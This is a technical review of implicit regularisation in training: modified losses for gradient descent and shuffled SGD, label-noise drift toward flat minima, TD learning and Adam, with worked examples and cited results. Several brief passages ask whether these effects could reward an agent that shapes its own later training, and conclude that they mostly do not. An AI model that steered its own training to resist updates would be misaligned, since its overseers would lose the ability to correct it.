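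Full-batch training often reaches a regime called the edge of stability, where the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. The modified loss cannot describe these oscillations, and *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes a different continuous model for them. The formula also applies only to plain gradient descent. Barrett and Dherin left other optimisers for future work, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) did the analysis for Adam and RMSProp.

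### A model with two parameters

Barrett and Dherin began with a model that has two parameters, a and b, and predicts abx from an input x. The only training example is x = 1 with target 0.6, so the loss is ½(0.6 − ab)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 0.6. The solutions on this curve differ in flatness. The trace of the Hessian at each one is a² + b², which reaches its minimum of 1.2 where a and b are equal.

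Starting from a = 2.8 and b = 3.5, gradient descent with α = 0.001 stayed close to gradient flow on the original loss. With α = 0.025 it took a longer route, close to gradient flow on the modified loss, and reached a different point on the curve, where the parameters were smaller and the curvature was lower. With α = 0.18 it jumped back and forth across the curve until it happened to land in a flat region.

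A calculation that Barrett and Dherin don't give shows why the moderate learning rate leads to a flatter solution. Gradient flow leaves a² − b² unchanged, but each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − α²(0.6 − ab)², which shrinks the difference as long as the steps are not too large. On the curve ab = 0.6, a smaller difference means a smaller a² + b². From the same starting point, gradient flow ends with a² + b² = 4.57, while gradient descent with α = 0.025 ends at about 4.18. More than half of the reduction in a² − b² happens in the first step, when the error is largest.

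The effect is real, but here it covers only a small part of the distance to the flattest solution. To go further, Barrett and Dherin added an explicit penalty of the same form to the loss, forty times as strong as the implicit one at α = 0.025, and minimised the sum with very small steps. This path ended in the flattest part of the curve. Gradient descent could not have produced such a strong penalty implicitly, because training would have diverged at the learning rate required.

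### Experiments with neural networks

Barrett and Dherin predicted that larger learning rates in real networks would lead to smaller gradients relative to the loss, flatter solutions, higher test accuracy and less sensitivity to noise in the parameters.

They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with six widths from 50 to 1,600 units per layer and seven learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They left out any network that failed to fit the training data perfectly and compared the rest, each at its point of highest test accuracy. Wider networks and networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller mean squared gradients and higher test accuracy.

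To examine flatness, the pair took networks with 400 units per layer and multiplied every parameter by random noise, changing it by up to 300% of its original size. They call the loss surface flat where its slope, ‖∇L‖, is small. The perturbations matter because the slope is zero at an exact minimum, however sharp the minimum is. A small slope at some distance from a minimum indicates low curvature around it. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller slopes before and after the perturbations, and the perturbations reduced their accuracy less.

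The pattern also held for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. As the learning rate rose from 0.005 to 0.2, the mean squared gradient fell and test accuracy rose.

All this agrees with the theory, but a network with a larger learning rate also gets further in the same number of steps, and gradients shrink as training progresses. Dividing the squared gradient by the loss doesn't fully correct for this, because the ratio also falls during training at every learning rate. Barrett and Dherin's best control was to stop the networks after equal *physical time* (the number of steps multiplied by α), so networks with large learning rates took far fewer steps. With this control, the ratio was still smaller for larger learning rates after long enough training.

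Noise is another possible cause, because with small batches a larger learning rate also amplifies the randomness of the updates. The theory is about full-batch descent, but most of the MNIST networks trained on batches of 32 images and the ResNet on batches of 512. Barrett and Dherin therefore repeated the 400-unit experiment with several batch sizes, including the full batch, and found the same relationships.

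The result for network size is harder to interpret and bears less directly on the theory than the evidence on learning rates. Barrett and Dherin write the penalty as the *mean* squared gradient multiplied by a strength of αm/4, where m is the number of parameters, and conclude that larger networks are regularized more strongly. But m cancels, so the product is (α/4)‖∇L‖² for a network of any size, and a mean over more parameters can be smaller even when the total is the same. They defend the choice by showing that αm/4 correlates with test accuracy, but wider networks could do better for many reasons.

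### Adding the penalty explicitly

Adding the penalty to the loss separates its effect from the other effects of the learning rate. When Barrett and Dherin did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose by more than 12%, which they present as an initial demonstration. This is good evidence that penalising the gradient can improve generalisation. However, the experimenter chooses the strength of an explicit penalty, while the learning rate fixes the strength of the implicit one at α/4. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy of ordinary networks comes from the implicit penalty.

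Explicit gradient penalties are related to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat solutions. SAM moves a small distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original point. To first order, the gradient at the uphill point is g + ρHg/‖g‖, which is the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) treats SAM as a special case of a gradient penalty, with penalty strength ρ.

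According to *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024), how much an explicit gradient-norm penalty improves generalisation depends critically on a part of the Hessian that analyses often leave out. A small gradient norm by itself therefore does not guarantee better test accuracy.

### What the penalty cannot do

At every stationary point of the loss, g is zero and so is the penalty. In the two-parameter model, the modified loss is exactly zero along the whole curve ab = 0.6, for flat and sharp solutions alike. The penalty changes the path by which training reaches the curve, and hence where it arrives, but it does not rank the exact minima and cannot move the parameters along the curve once they are there. (Noise can, but only if it persists on the curve, for instance because the target varies randomly from step to step.)

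The penalty also does not help training escape from a poor local minimum. Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of the modified loss. If L is never negative, the two losses are also zero at the same points. Full-batch descent can leave a sharp minimum when the learning rate is large, but the modified loss does not describe descent at learning rates that large.

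The penalty favours models with small gradients, which change little at the next update. This gives training a preference for models that resist further training, which is relevant to an agent that shapes its own training, but the effect is tightly limited. The gradient of the modified loss is (I + (α/2)H)g. If every eigenvalue of H is above −2/α, this is zero only where g is zero, and following it downhill always lowers L. The penalty can therefore speed up or slow down the removal of a behaviour, but it can't make training settle on a behaviour that the gradient of L would still reduce.

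The daily gift example shows how small the effect can be. Suppose the agent gives with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise takes 1 point for itself. The trainer follows the exact gradient of the expected reward that today's action earns today, so the loss is −(1 − p). Its gradient is p(1 − p) and its second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, the second derivative is negative and the penalty pushes towards giving more often, because a policy that almost always gives has a smaller gradient. But the second derivative never falls below about −0.096, so with α = 0.1 the penalty slows the decline of giving by less than 0.5%. Once p drops below one half, the penalty speeds up the decline. The 10 points that the next day's agent receives do not enter this calculation, so the penalty gives the agent no credit for what its action does for later episodes.

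## One shuffled epoch: a penalty on disagreement between batches

In practice, trainers usually shuffle the examples, split them into minibatches, take one SGD step on each, then reshuffle. One pass through the data is an epoch. The gradient now changes from step to step because both the parameters and the batch change, so the second-order term no longer reduces to Hg. But the batches in an epoch are not independent, since together they must make up the whole dataset. This adds a second penalty to the one from full-batch descent.

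In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) found this penalty by applying backward error analysis to a whole epoch instead of a single step.

### The average over batch orders

Suppose N examples make up m batches of B examples each. Let g₁, …, gₘ and H₁, …, Hₘ be the gradients and Hessians of the batch losses at the starting point θ₀. The full loss L is the average of the batch losses, with gradient g and Hessian H. Extending the two-step expansion to m steps, the epoch ends at

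θ₀ − mαg + α² · (sum of Hₖgⱼ over all pairs in which batch j comes before batch k) + O(α³)

The first-order part is the same for every order of the batches. Only the second-order part depends on the order.

Now average over all possible orders. For any two different batches, j comes before k in half of them, so the average is half the sum of Hₖgⱼ over all j ≠ k. If the sum also included j = k, it would be m²Hg. Removing those pairs gives

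½(m²Hg − ΣHₖgₖ)

Gradient flow on L for the same total time, mα, ends at θ₀ − mαg + ½α²m²Hg. The terms in m²Hg cancel, and the average end point of the epoch differs from the flow by −½α²ΣHₖgₖ. Each Hₖgₖ is the gradient of ½‖gₖ‖². Spread over a time of mα, the difference is what one would get by following the flow on

L + (α/4m) Σ‖gₖ‖²

This is the modified loss of shuffled SGD. To this order, the extra movement follows, on average, the gradient of a specific function.

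The deviations gₖ − g add up to zero, so the mean of ‖gₖ‖² is ‖g‖² + V, where V is the mean of ‖gₖ − g‖². The modified loss is therefore

L + (α/4)‖g‖² + (α/4)V

The middle term is the penalty from full-batch descent. The last one penalises the variance of the gradient between batches.

The size of V depends on the batch size. Averaged over all ways of cutting up the dataset, it is

V = (N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ/B

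where Γ is the mean squared distance between a single example's gradient and g. When one batch holds the whole dataset, V is zero. When B is much smaller than N, the variance penalty is about (α/4B)Γ, so doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Practitioners already used this scaling rule, and Smith and colleagues confirmed it on CIFAR-10: different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy at the same α/B, provided the batches were not too large.

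### Sampling with and without replacement

The variance penalty exists because each example appears exactly once. If the first batch's gradient lies to one side of g, the remaining batches must on average lie to the other side. Averaged over all pairs of different batches, the inner product of their deviations is −V/(m − 1), and so the average inner product of their gradients is

‖g‖² − V/(m − 1)

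As in the Reptile analysis, each pair of steps shifts the parameters, relative to where frozen gradients would take them, in the direction that raises this inner product and so lowers V. Each pair has a tiny effect when m is large, but an epoch contains ½m(m − 1) pairs, so the total effect is proportional to m.

If the trainer instead draws every batch independently from the dataset (sampling with replacement), the deviations are uncorrelated. The average of Hₖgⱼ is then Hg, and V drops out of the mean movement at order α². In *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, Beneventano (2023) likewise describes the average path of SGD with replacement as the same as that of full-batch descent, whereas shuffling adds a drift. Strictly, the two paths agree only up to order α², because at order α³ the noise of independent batches combines with the third derivatives of the loss.

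*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) states that SGD with replacement also penalises Γ/B, which is correct when each step is compared with gradient flow on its own batch. Relative to gradient flow on L, there is no net penalty, because a sequence of flows on independent batches drifts towards larger variance by exactly the amount that the penalty removes.

When training uses each example only once, the penalty is present relative to the loss on the collected examples but not relative to the loss on the distribution they came from. The result of Dandi and colleagues also depended on the comparison. An agent that collects new episodes for each update is in a similar position, except that its policy affects what it collects.

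### The uv model with each task once

In the two-parameter model from the Reptile section, the output is uv, the two tasks have targets +1 and −1, and training starts at u = 1 and v = 0 with α = 0.1. If each task is one batch, an epoch has two steps. When v = 0, g is zero and V is u², so the modified loss is ½ + 0.025u². Its slope at u = 1 is 0.05, and the epoch covers a time of 0.2, so u should fall by 0.01, to 0.990.

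The actual steps match this result except for a third-order difference of 0.001 in u. They end at the u = 0.989 already calculated, with v = −0.01 if the +1 task comes first and v = +0.01 if it comes second. Two steps on the *same* task raised u to 1.009, so changing which batches follow one another reversed the direction in which u moves.

If training continues, u shrinks by about 1% per epoch and halves in roughly 65 epochs. L does not counteract the decline. At u = ½, the model learns either task a quarter as fast as it did at the start.

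The variance penalty can move the parameters along a valley of equally good solutions, because it remains wherever the batch gradients differ. Full-batch descent can't do this, because its penalty vanishes at every minimum of L. Smith and colleagues point out that a minimum of L need not be a minimum of the modified loss. But if a network fits every training example perfectly, all the example gradients are zero and both penalties vanish.

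So shuffled SGD can favour parameters that later batches will hardly move, even when this doesn't lower the loss. This comes closer to a reward for shaping later updates than anything in full-batch descent. But the derivation assumes that the model trains on the same batches, in some order, whatever it does, so no term rewards an output for changing the next batch.

### One actual order instead of the average

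Averaging over orders removes the final v of −0.01 or +0.01, but a real run has only one order and keeps it. (One can cancel most of it by running a second epoch through the same batches in reverse, a construction from Smith and colleagues. In the uv model, the sequence +1, −1, −1, +1 ends at u = 0.978 and v = 0.002.)

Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derive a modified loss for the actual sequence. For two steps, with L̄ as the average of the two batch losses, it is

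L̄ + (α/2)‖∇L̄‖² − (α/2) ∇L₂·g₁

Here g₁ is fixed at its value at θ₀, while the other gradients vary with θ. Rosca and Deisenroth interpret the last term as favoring a larger inner product between the current gradient and the previous one, either by aligning them or by making the current gradient longer.

Freezing g₁ makes this possible. In general H₂g₁ is not the gradient of any function, but if g₁ is a constant vector, it is the gradient of ∇L₂·g₁. But this function describes only the two steps that start at θ₀, and the next two steps need a new one. Any vector at a single point is the gradient of some function, so the existence of this modified loss is no evidence that a single objective governs the whole run. The modified loss also contains no shaping term, because differentiating ∇L₂·g₁ with g₁ frozen gives only H₂g₁. Rosca and Deisenroth report no experiments and leave empirical checks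 to future work.

### How many batches the analysis allows

The derivation by Smith and colleagues drops terms of order (mα)³, so mα, the number of batches times the learning rate, must be small. They call this an extreme approximation because m is usually large. Their main experiment trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, or about 1,560 steps per epoch. At the best learning rate, 2⁻⁶, mα is about 24. The approximation's accuracy depends on mα times the curvature, so it may still hold along very flat directions but can't hold along sharp ones.

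Beneventano relaxes the condition by allowing the learning rate times the curvature to be of order 1, though he still requires the total movement in an epoch to be small. In his result, the variance penalty matches the formula of Smith and colleagues in directions of low curvature but almost disappears in directions of high curvature, where shuffled SGD moves on average like SGD with replacement. This suggests that the penalty mostly acts along the flat directions of the loss, as it does in the uv model, where u changes along a line of minima.

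### Tests with an explicit penalty

The approximation is doubtful at practical learning rates, so evidence for the penalty in real networks has to come from experiments. Smith and colleagues added (λ/4m)Σ‖gₖ‖² to the loss, with λ in place of α. They trained a small Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs without momentum, at a learning rate of 2⁻⁹, where the implicit penalty is weak. The explicit penalty raised test accuracy, and its best strength was λ = 2⁻⁶, the same value as the best learning rate without the explicit penalty.

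A second result suggests that the penalty accounts for much of the benefit of large learning rates. In ordinary training, the learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy, but with λ = 2⁻⁶ the two were equal.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the match was looser. The best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, and the best explicit strength λ was eight times as large, at 2⁻², although λ = 2⁻⁴ did about as well as the best learning rate. The reported CIFAR-10 accuracies are somewhat inflated because they average the best five of seven runs and use each run's highest test accuracy.

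Smith and colleagues also tried *n-step SGD*, which takes n steps of size α on each batch before moving to the next. This separates the effect of the penalty from that of gradient noise, another possible explanation for why small batches help. To first order, the noise depends on nα/B, the total step size per batch divided by the batch size, while the strength of the penalty depends only on α.

Several steps on one batch resemble Reptile with the batch as the task, and they push V up. But pairs of steps on different batches push V down more strongly, and the net effect per step is the same as in ordinary shuffled SGD. In the uv model, two steps on the +1 task raise u to 1.009, and two more on the −1 task lower it to 0.979. Two ordinary epochs, with one step per task in each, leave u at 0.978.

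With a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, even though the 16-step version made sixteen times as many updates in the same 400 epochs. Smith and colleagues attribute the drop to training becoming unstable at smaller α when n is larger, which limits the penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy followed α rather than nα, and every n did about equally well at its best learning rate. Both results count against the noise explanation. The drop on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence for the penalty, because instability caused it indirectly and the small-step theory doesn't cover instability.

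### Which penalties recover small-batch accuracy

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, started from the observation that networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data, and examined which explicit penalties close the gap. They trained ResNet-18 networks with batches of 128 or 5,120 images. For the penalties, they divided each large batch into "micro-batches" of 128 and penalised a quantity averaged over these:

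- the squared norm of the gradient, as in the modified loss;
- the Fisher trace, which is the same quantity computed with labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the true labels;
- two measures based on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, which weight the outputs equally or at random and ignore the loss.

The team tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

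| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Batches of 5,120 | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| … with gradient-norm penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| … with Fisher-trace penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| … with equal-weight Jacobian penalty | 90.41 | 65.95 | 22.86 | 91.76 |
| … with random-weight Jacobian penalty | 90.46 | 66.41 | 26.07 | 92.08 |

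The gradient-norm penalty recovered most of the gap on all four datasets, and the Fisher trace penalty recovered all of it on three. The Jacobian penalties helped little or did harm. The errors on the actual examples therefore seem to matter, not just how sensitive the network is to its parameters in general.

Novack and colleagues leave the factor of ¼ out of their penalty, so a strength of 0.025 should match small-batch training at their learning rate of 0.1. The tuned strength was 0.01 on all four datasets, which is the right order of magnitude. For a different network, VGG11 on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 0.0375, but the tuned strength was 0.5, about 13 times as large.

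Gradients vary less between larger micro-batches, so a penalty computed on them should have less effect. On CIFAR-100, raising the micro-batch size from 128 to 2,560 cut the accuracy of the gradient-norm method from 70.22% to 64.23%, which is lower than training with no penalty. This supports the idea that the variance part of the modified loss matters more than the full-gradient part. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the Fisher trace penalty reached 37.71% accuracy with micro-batches of 2,560, keeping most of its advantage.

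Novack and colleagues also narrowed the gap without the penalty, using "grafting", which moves in the direction of the large-batch gradient but takes the length of the step from a micro-batch gradient. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this nearly matched small-batch accuracy without producing gradient norms like those of small-batch training. On CIFAR-100 it reached about 68%, compared with 71% for small batches. They warn against drawing conclusions from CIFAR-10 alone, and cite the work of Smith and colleagues as one example of this.

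### Graph networks, momentum and Adam

The requirement that mα be small is less of a problem when an epoch has few batches. In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) trained networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as products in a network of joint purchases, using information from neighbouring nodes. They split the nodes at random into at most 15 batches and trained on each batch with only the edges inside it. The derivation still applies, except that L becomes the average loss on these reduced graphs, which differs from the loss on the full graph.

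One experiment compared three ways of training on a graph of 2.45 million products. Training on the full graph with plain SGD gave 72.04% test accuracy. Adding up the gradients of all batches and making one update, which removes the variance penalty, gave 70.94%. Making a separate update after each batch, which restores the penalty, gave 77.70%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that both the sampling and the chain of separate updates contribute to the result. But separate updates also mean several times as many steps per epoch, and the extra progress could account for some or all of the gain. With Adam, the summed gradients reached 83.01% and the separate updates 83.15%, a difference well within the margin of error. They also attribute much of the success of random batches to the variance penalty, even though the gradient variance they measured before training was orders of magnitude smaller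 for random batches than for other sampling methods. A small penalty can have a useful gradient, but the measurements don't establish that this one does.

Wang and colleagues consider extending their theory to Adam with minibatches an open problem. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, provide an approximate analysis for ordinary data. They begin with momentum, which shrinks the weight of a past gradient by a factor β at every step. Averaging over shuffles, they compare it with an algorithm that recomputes all those past batch gradients at the current parameters. Relative to this algorithm, momentum adds a penalty of αβ/(2(1 − β)²) on ‖g‖² and one of αβ/(2(1 − β²)) on Γ/B. For β = 0.9, the coefficients are 45α and about 2.4α. One can't simply add these penalties to those of plain SGD, because they are measured against a different baseline.

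Adam keeps a running average of gradients, controlled by β₁, and one of squared gradients, controlled by β₂. According to Cattaneo and Shigida, these averages can bias training away from flatter regions. With large batches, raising β₂ while holding β₁ fixed strengthens this effect. With small batches, gradient noise reverses the dependence, so raising β₂ can counteract the effect. They report that small language-model runs and a larger single-pass pretraining run support these predictions qualitatively. The direction of Adam's implicit bias can therefore depend on batch size, β₁ and β₂.

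## Noisy training near a minimum: a slow drift towards flat solutions

The penalties on gradient size and on disagreement between batches both vanish once a network fits every training example perfectly, so they don't favour any one of the many parameter settings that may achieve this. But if something keeps the gradients noisy, such as labels that change at random, the parameters keep jittering around the set of minima. The jitter slowly moves them along this set, usually towards flatter regions.

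This drift is of order α² per step, like the second-order term, but it comes from the third derivative of the loss rather than from a Hessian times a gradient.

### How jitter becomes drift

Take the loss ½(1 + y²)x², which has two parameters, x and y. It is zero wherever x = 0, so the minima form a line, and y gives the position along it. The curvature across the line is h = 1 + y², so the flattest minimum is at y = 0. Suppose that each gradient in the x direction carries independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². One step of SGD is then

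x ← (1 − αh)x − α · noise

y ← y − αyx²

Without noise, a run that started at x = 0 would stay there and y would never move. With noise, x keeps getting knocked off the line while the loss pulls it back. The two balance when the variance of x is

ασ²/(h(2 − αh)) ≈ ασ²/(2h)

The average of x is zero, but the average of x² equals this variance. On average, therefore, each step changes y by about

−α²σ²y/(2(1 + y²))

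At y = 1, with α = 0.01 and σ = 1, x is typically about 0.05 from the line and y falls by 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per step. The jitter in x reaches its full size within about a hundred steps, whereas y takes about 21,000 steps to halve. With α = 0.001, halving y takes a hundred times as many steps. In general, the number of steps needed to move a fixed distance along the minima is proportional to 1/α².

A short expansion around a starting point misses most of this drift. After j steps from x = 0, the variance of x is only about jα²σ², so the next step moves y by order α³. Once j reaches about 1/α, the variance levels off at order α, and the drift grows to order α² per step.

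For a general loss with Hessian H, let S be the covariance matrix of the jitter. Averaging the gradient over the jitter adds half the third derivative of the loss applied to S. This term is the gradient of ½ tr(SH) with S held fixed, so the drift reduces curvature most strongly in the directions where the parameters jitter most.

Holding S fixed matters when asking about later updates, because moving along the minima also changes the jitter. In the example, the jitter raises the average loss by ½h times the variance of x. This is about ασ²/4 for every y, because x varies more where the valley is flatter, which offsets the lower curvature. A procedure that chose y to get a low average loss over many later updates would therefore gain almost nothing by choosing y = 0 over y = 1, but SGD still drifts to y = 0. It would do so even if the noise had variance 1/(1 + y²), which is larger where the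 valley is flatter and makes the average loss at y = 0 twice that at y = 1. So the drift does not reward lower loss later in training.

### Label noise

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied networks trained on squared error with fresh random noise added to the label at every step. (An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a random walk with a pull back towards its centre, like x in the example.) Near a perfect fit, the strength of label noise in each direction is exactly proportional to the curvature. The pull back is also stronger where the curvature is higher, so the jitter ends up equally large in every curved direction.

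S then hardly depends on position along the minima, and the drift follows the gradient of a single function, the trace of the Hessian. The valley example becomes a label-noise problem if we treat the loss as the squared error of a model with output x√(1 + y²) and target 0. With label noise of variance σ², the variance of x is about ασ²/2 everywhere, and y drifts by −α²σ²y/2 per step, which at y = 1 is twice as fast as before. In this special case the drift does lower the average loss.

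Blanc and colleagues' theorem is local. It assumes bounded noise, bounded derivatives up to third order, a small enough α and a start near zero training error. If, to first order, moving along the zero-error solutions could reduce the trace, SGD leaves the neighbourhood, travelling a distance of order α^0.4 in α^−1.6 steps. Otherwise it stays close for that many steps. The distance shrinks to zero as α does, so the theorem alone does not explain large changes in a network.

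Their experiments ran for longer. In one, a model had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. SGD reached zero training error with or without label noise. The test error went to zero only with label noise, and much later, on a time scale that fits 1/α². In another, small networks fitted a curve through 12 points. The curves approached simple interpolations with label noise, but differed from one random initialization to the next without it.

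Two later papers extended the theory to longer runs. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

L + (ασ²/B)R

where B is the batch size and R is approximately a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. They require a smooth model, a start near a perfect fit, and a loss that is not too flat near its minima. The learning rate need not be tiny, but α times the largest curvature must stay below 2 by a fixed margin. As it approaches 2, R penalises the largest eigenvalue much more heavily than the rest.

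Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, instead let α go to zero while the number of steps grows as 1/α². They assume that the minima form a smooth surface, that the loss curves upwards in every direction off it, and that gradient flow from nearby leads back to it. Their result covers any noise covariance, and for label noise it again gives steady movement along the surface towards a smaller trace.

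They also found a case in which this movement lets SGD learn from fewer examples. The model is linear in its inputs, but each of its d coefficients is a difference of two squared parameters. The true rule uses only κ of the d inputs. SGD with label noise recovers the rule from almost any starting point with a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, whereas gradient descent from large initial parameters needs a number proportional to d.

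The best evidence from a standard network comes from Damian and colleagues. They took two ResNet-18 image classifiers that already fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly but generalised badly, and continued training them with 20% of the labels flipped at random. The first came from full-batch training and had 76% test accuracy. They had trained the second on random labels first, so that it would generalise badly, and it had 48%. Label noise raised the first to the accuracy that ordinary minibatch SGD reaches from a random start, and the second to within 1% of it. The trace of the Hessian fell as test accuracy rose. A better fit to the training set cannot explain the improvement, because both networks already fitted it perfectly, but the correlation does not prove that flatness was the cause.

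### When the noise is different

Ordinary minibatch SGD would not have left either of those starting points, because its noise vanishes along with the gradients at a perfect fit. However, Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise of fixed size is the same as ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each input twice, with two conflicting labels. Data that no model can fit exactly may therefore produce a similar drift without added noise, although Blanc et al. leave a general proof to future work.

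Which kind of flatness the drift favours depends on the noise. In the theory's simplest case, the noise is equally strong in all directions, and Li and colleagues find that the drift then reduces the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, not their sum. (Their formula for this case has a coefficient of ½, but their general equation gives ¼, which agrees with the valley example.) Noise along the surface of minima adds a random walk to the drift.

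For noise other than label noise, there may be no fixed preference. The matrix S changes as the parameters move, so ½ tr(SH) with S held fixed is a different function at each point. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever, which would be impossible if every step lowered the same function. So several steps together optimise something beyond the loss under label noise, but not necessarily under other kinds of noise.

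### Temporal-difference learning

Some reinforcement-learning systems learn a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains it by comparing successive predictions. After an action earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the target for Q(s, a) is

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The update treats this target as a constant, so in general it is not the gradient of any loss.

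Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, applied the label-noise analysis to this update. Under a simplifying assumption that makes the jitter equal in all directions, they find that the drift favours small values of

Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ Σ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)

with the gradient at (s′, a′) held fixed. The first sum is the usual flatness penalty. The second rewards gradient alignment between consecutive situations. For the last layer of the network, this means a large inner product between their features, the internal numbers from which the network computes its prediction.

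Similar features are harmful here because an update that raises Q(s, a) also raises Q(s′, a′), and therefore the target. Kumar and colleagues prove that TD learning with a linear model on fixed features fails to converge when the inner products between consecutive features are large enough.

The tests used fixed sets of recorded Atari play, so the agent's behaviour could not affect its data. The inner products kept rising under TD learning and Q-learning, even after the average predicted value had levelled off. They stayed low when the network predicted the recorded returns, and also when the target used the next action in the recording. The theory accounts for this last result. If every pair (s′, a′) also appears as a pair (s, a), the first sum keeps that pair's gradient small. The first sum does not constrain the gradient in this way for a next action that never occurs in the data.

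The remedy, also called DR3, adds a penalty on the inner products. The table gives normalised scores over 17 games, averaged over all of training, for two existing methods: CQL, which penalises erroneous value estimates, and REM, which combines several value functions.

| Recorded data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
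| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The penalty helped in every case, but it would also help if something other than noise made the features similar. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true noise covariance in practice. In another test, they continued training from a good network with low inner products. Its play deteriorated while the training error stayed small, which counts against poor fitting as the cause. They describe the deterioration as immediate, which is surprising for a drift that should take about 1/α² steps, though both an immediate decline and a slow drift could occur in a run of millions of updates.

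Here an implicit effect of SGD connects consecutive situations in an episode. It changes how the network represents them, but it doesn't reward an action for changing which situations the agent will learn from.

### Adam and flat regions

Adam divides its running average of gradients by the square root of its running average of squared gradients. The decay rates of these averages, β₁ and β₂, are usually 0.9 and 0.999, so the denominator averages over many more past steps than the numerator.

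For full-batch training, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* finds that this acts as though the loss contained the extra term

α(β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂))‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It approximates how much the loss can rise when every parameter may change by a small fixed amount, so it serves as a measure of sharpness. With the usual constants, the term is −990α‖g‖₁. The minus sign means that Adam resists moving to places with smaller gradients. Where gradients have been shrinking, the denominator still contains old, larger ones, and the steps come out too short.

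The sign reverses if β₁ is larger than β₂, or when the gradients become small compared with the constant Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the second case, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and penalises ‖g‖². In full-batch runs on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of network, generalisation was worse where the theory predicted a stronger push away from flat regions.

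With minibatches, raising β₂ has opposite effects for small and large batches. Cattaneo and Shigida relate the batch size where the effect reverses to the *simple noise scale*, the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the effect reverses at about twice the noise scale. If β₂ is fixed at 0.999 and β₁ varies instead, the reversal happens at about the noise scale, and raising β₁ helps only with large batches. They therefore suggest the usual values of β₁ and β₂ for small batches and equal values for large ones.

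Cattaneo and Shigida trained a small language model on WikiText-2 until it overfitted. A higher β₂ mostly improved the model's best validation score with small batches and made it worse with large ones. The effect of β₂ on sharpness also reversed with batch size in a 280-million-parameter model trained for one pass over about 25 billion tokens. Their derivation replaces each parameter's noise level with a single average and drops several terms, and they claim only to predict the direction of the effect.

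Both Adam analyses concern the size of the gradient, which is zero at a minimum, so they describe how Adam approaches the minima but not how noise moves it along them. Li and colleagues name this noise-driven movement in Adam as future work.

### The edge of stability

The small-step analyses fail when the curvature is too large for the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, once the curvature exceeds 2/α, each step jumps across the minimum and lands farther from it than before, as happened for x² with α = 1.1.

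The curvature of a network's loss tends to rise during training until it reaches this threshold, 2/α. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), the swings then grow and the loss rises, until the curvature suddenly drops below 2/α and the swings die down. This cycle, known as training at the edge of stability, repeats for the rest of training. When the paper trained a vision transformer with α = 0.01, the curvature reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps.

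The valley example shows why the curvature drops. Without noise and with α = 0.5, the threshold is 4. If training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 2, where the curvature is 5, the swings in x grow to about 0.5 in five steps, and the loss rises from 0.025 to 0.46. But each step also moves y by −αyx², so larger swings reduce y faster. By the tenth step, x is below 0.01 and the curvature has settled at about 2.6. The swings lower the curvature through the third derivative, just as noise does. Later steps are then stable, although every step used only the gradient of the current loss and did not reward later stability.

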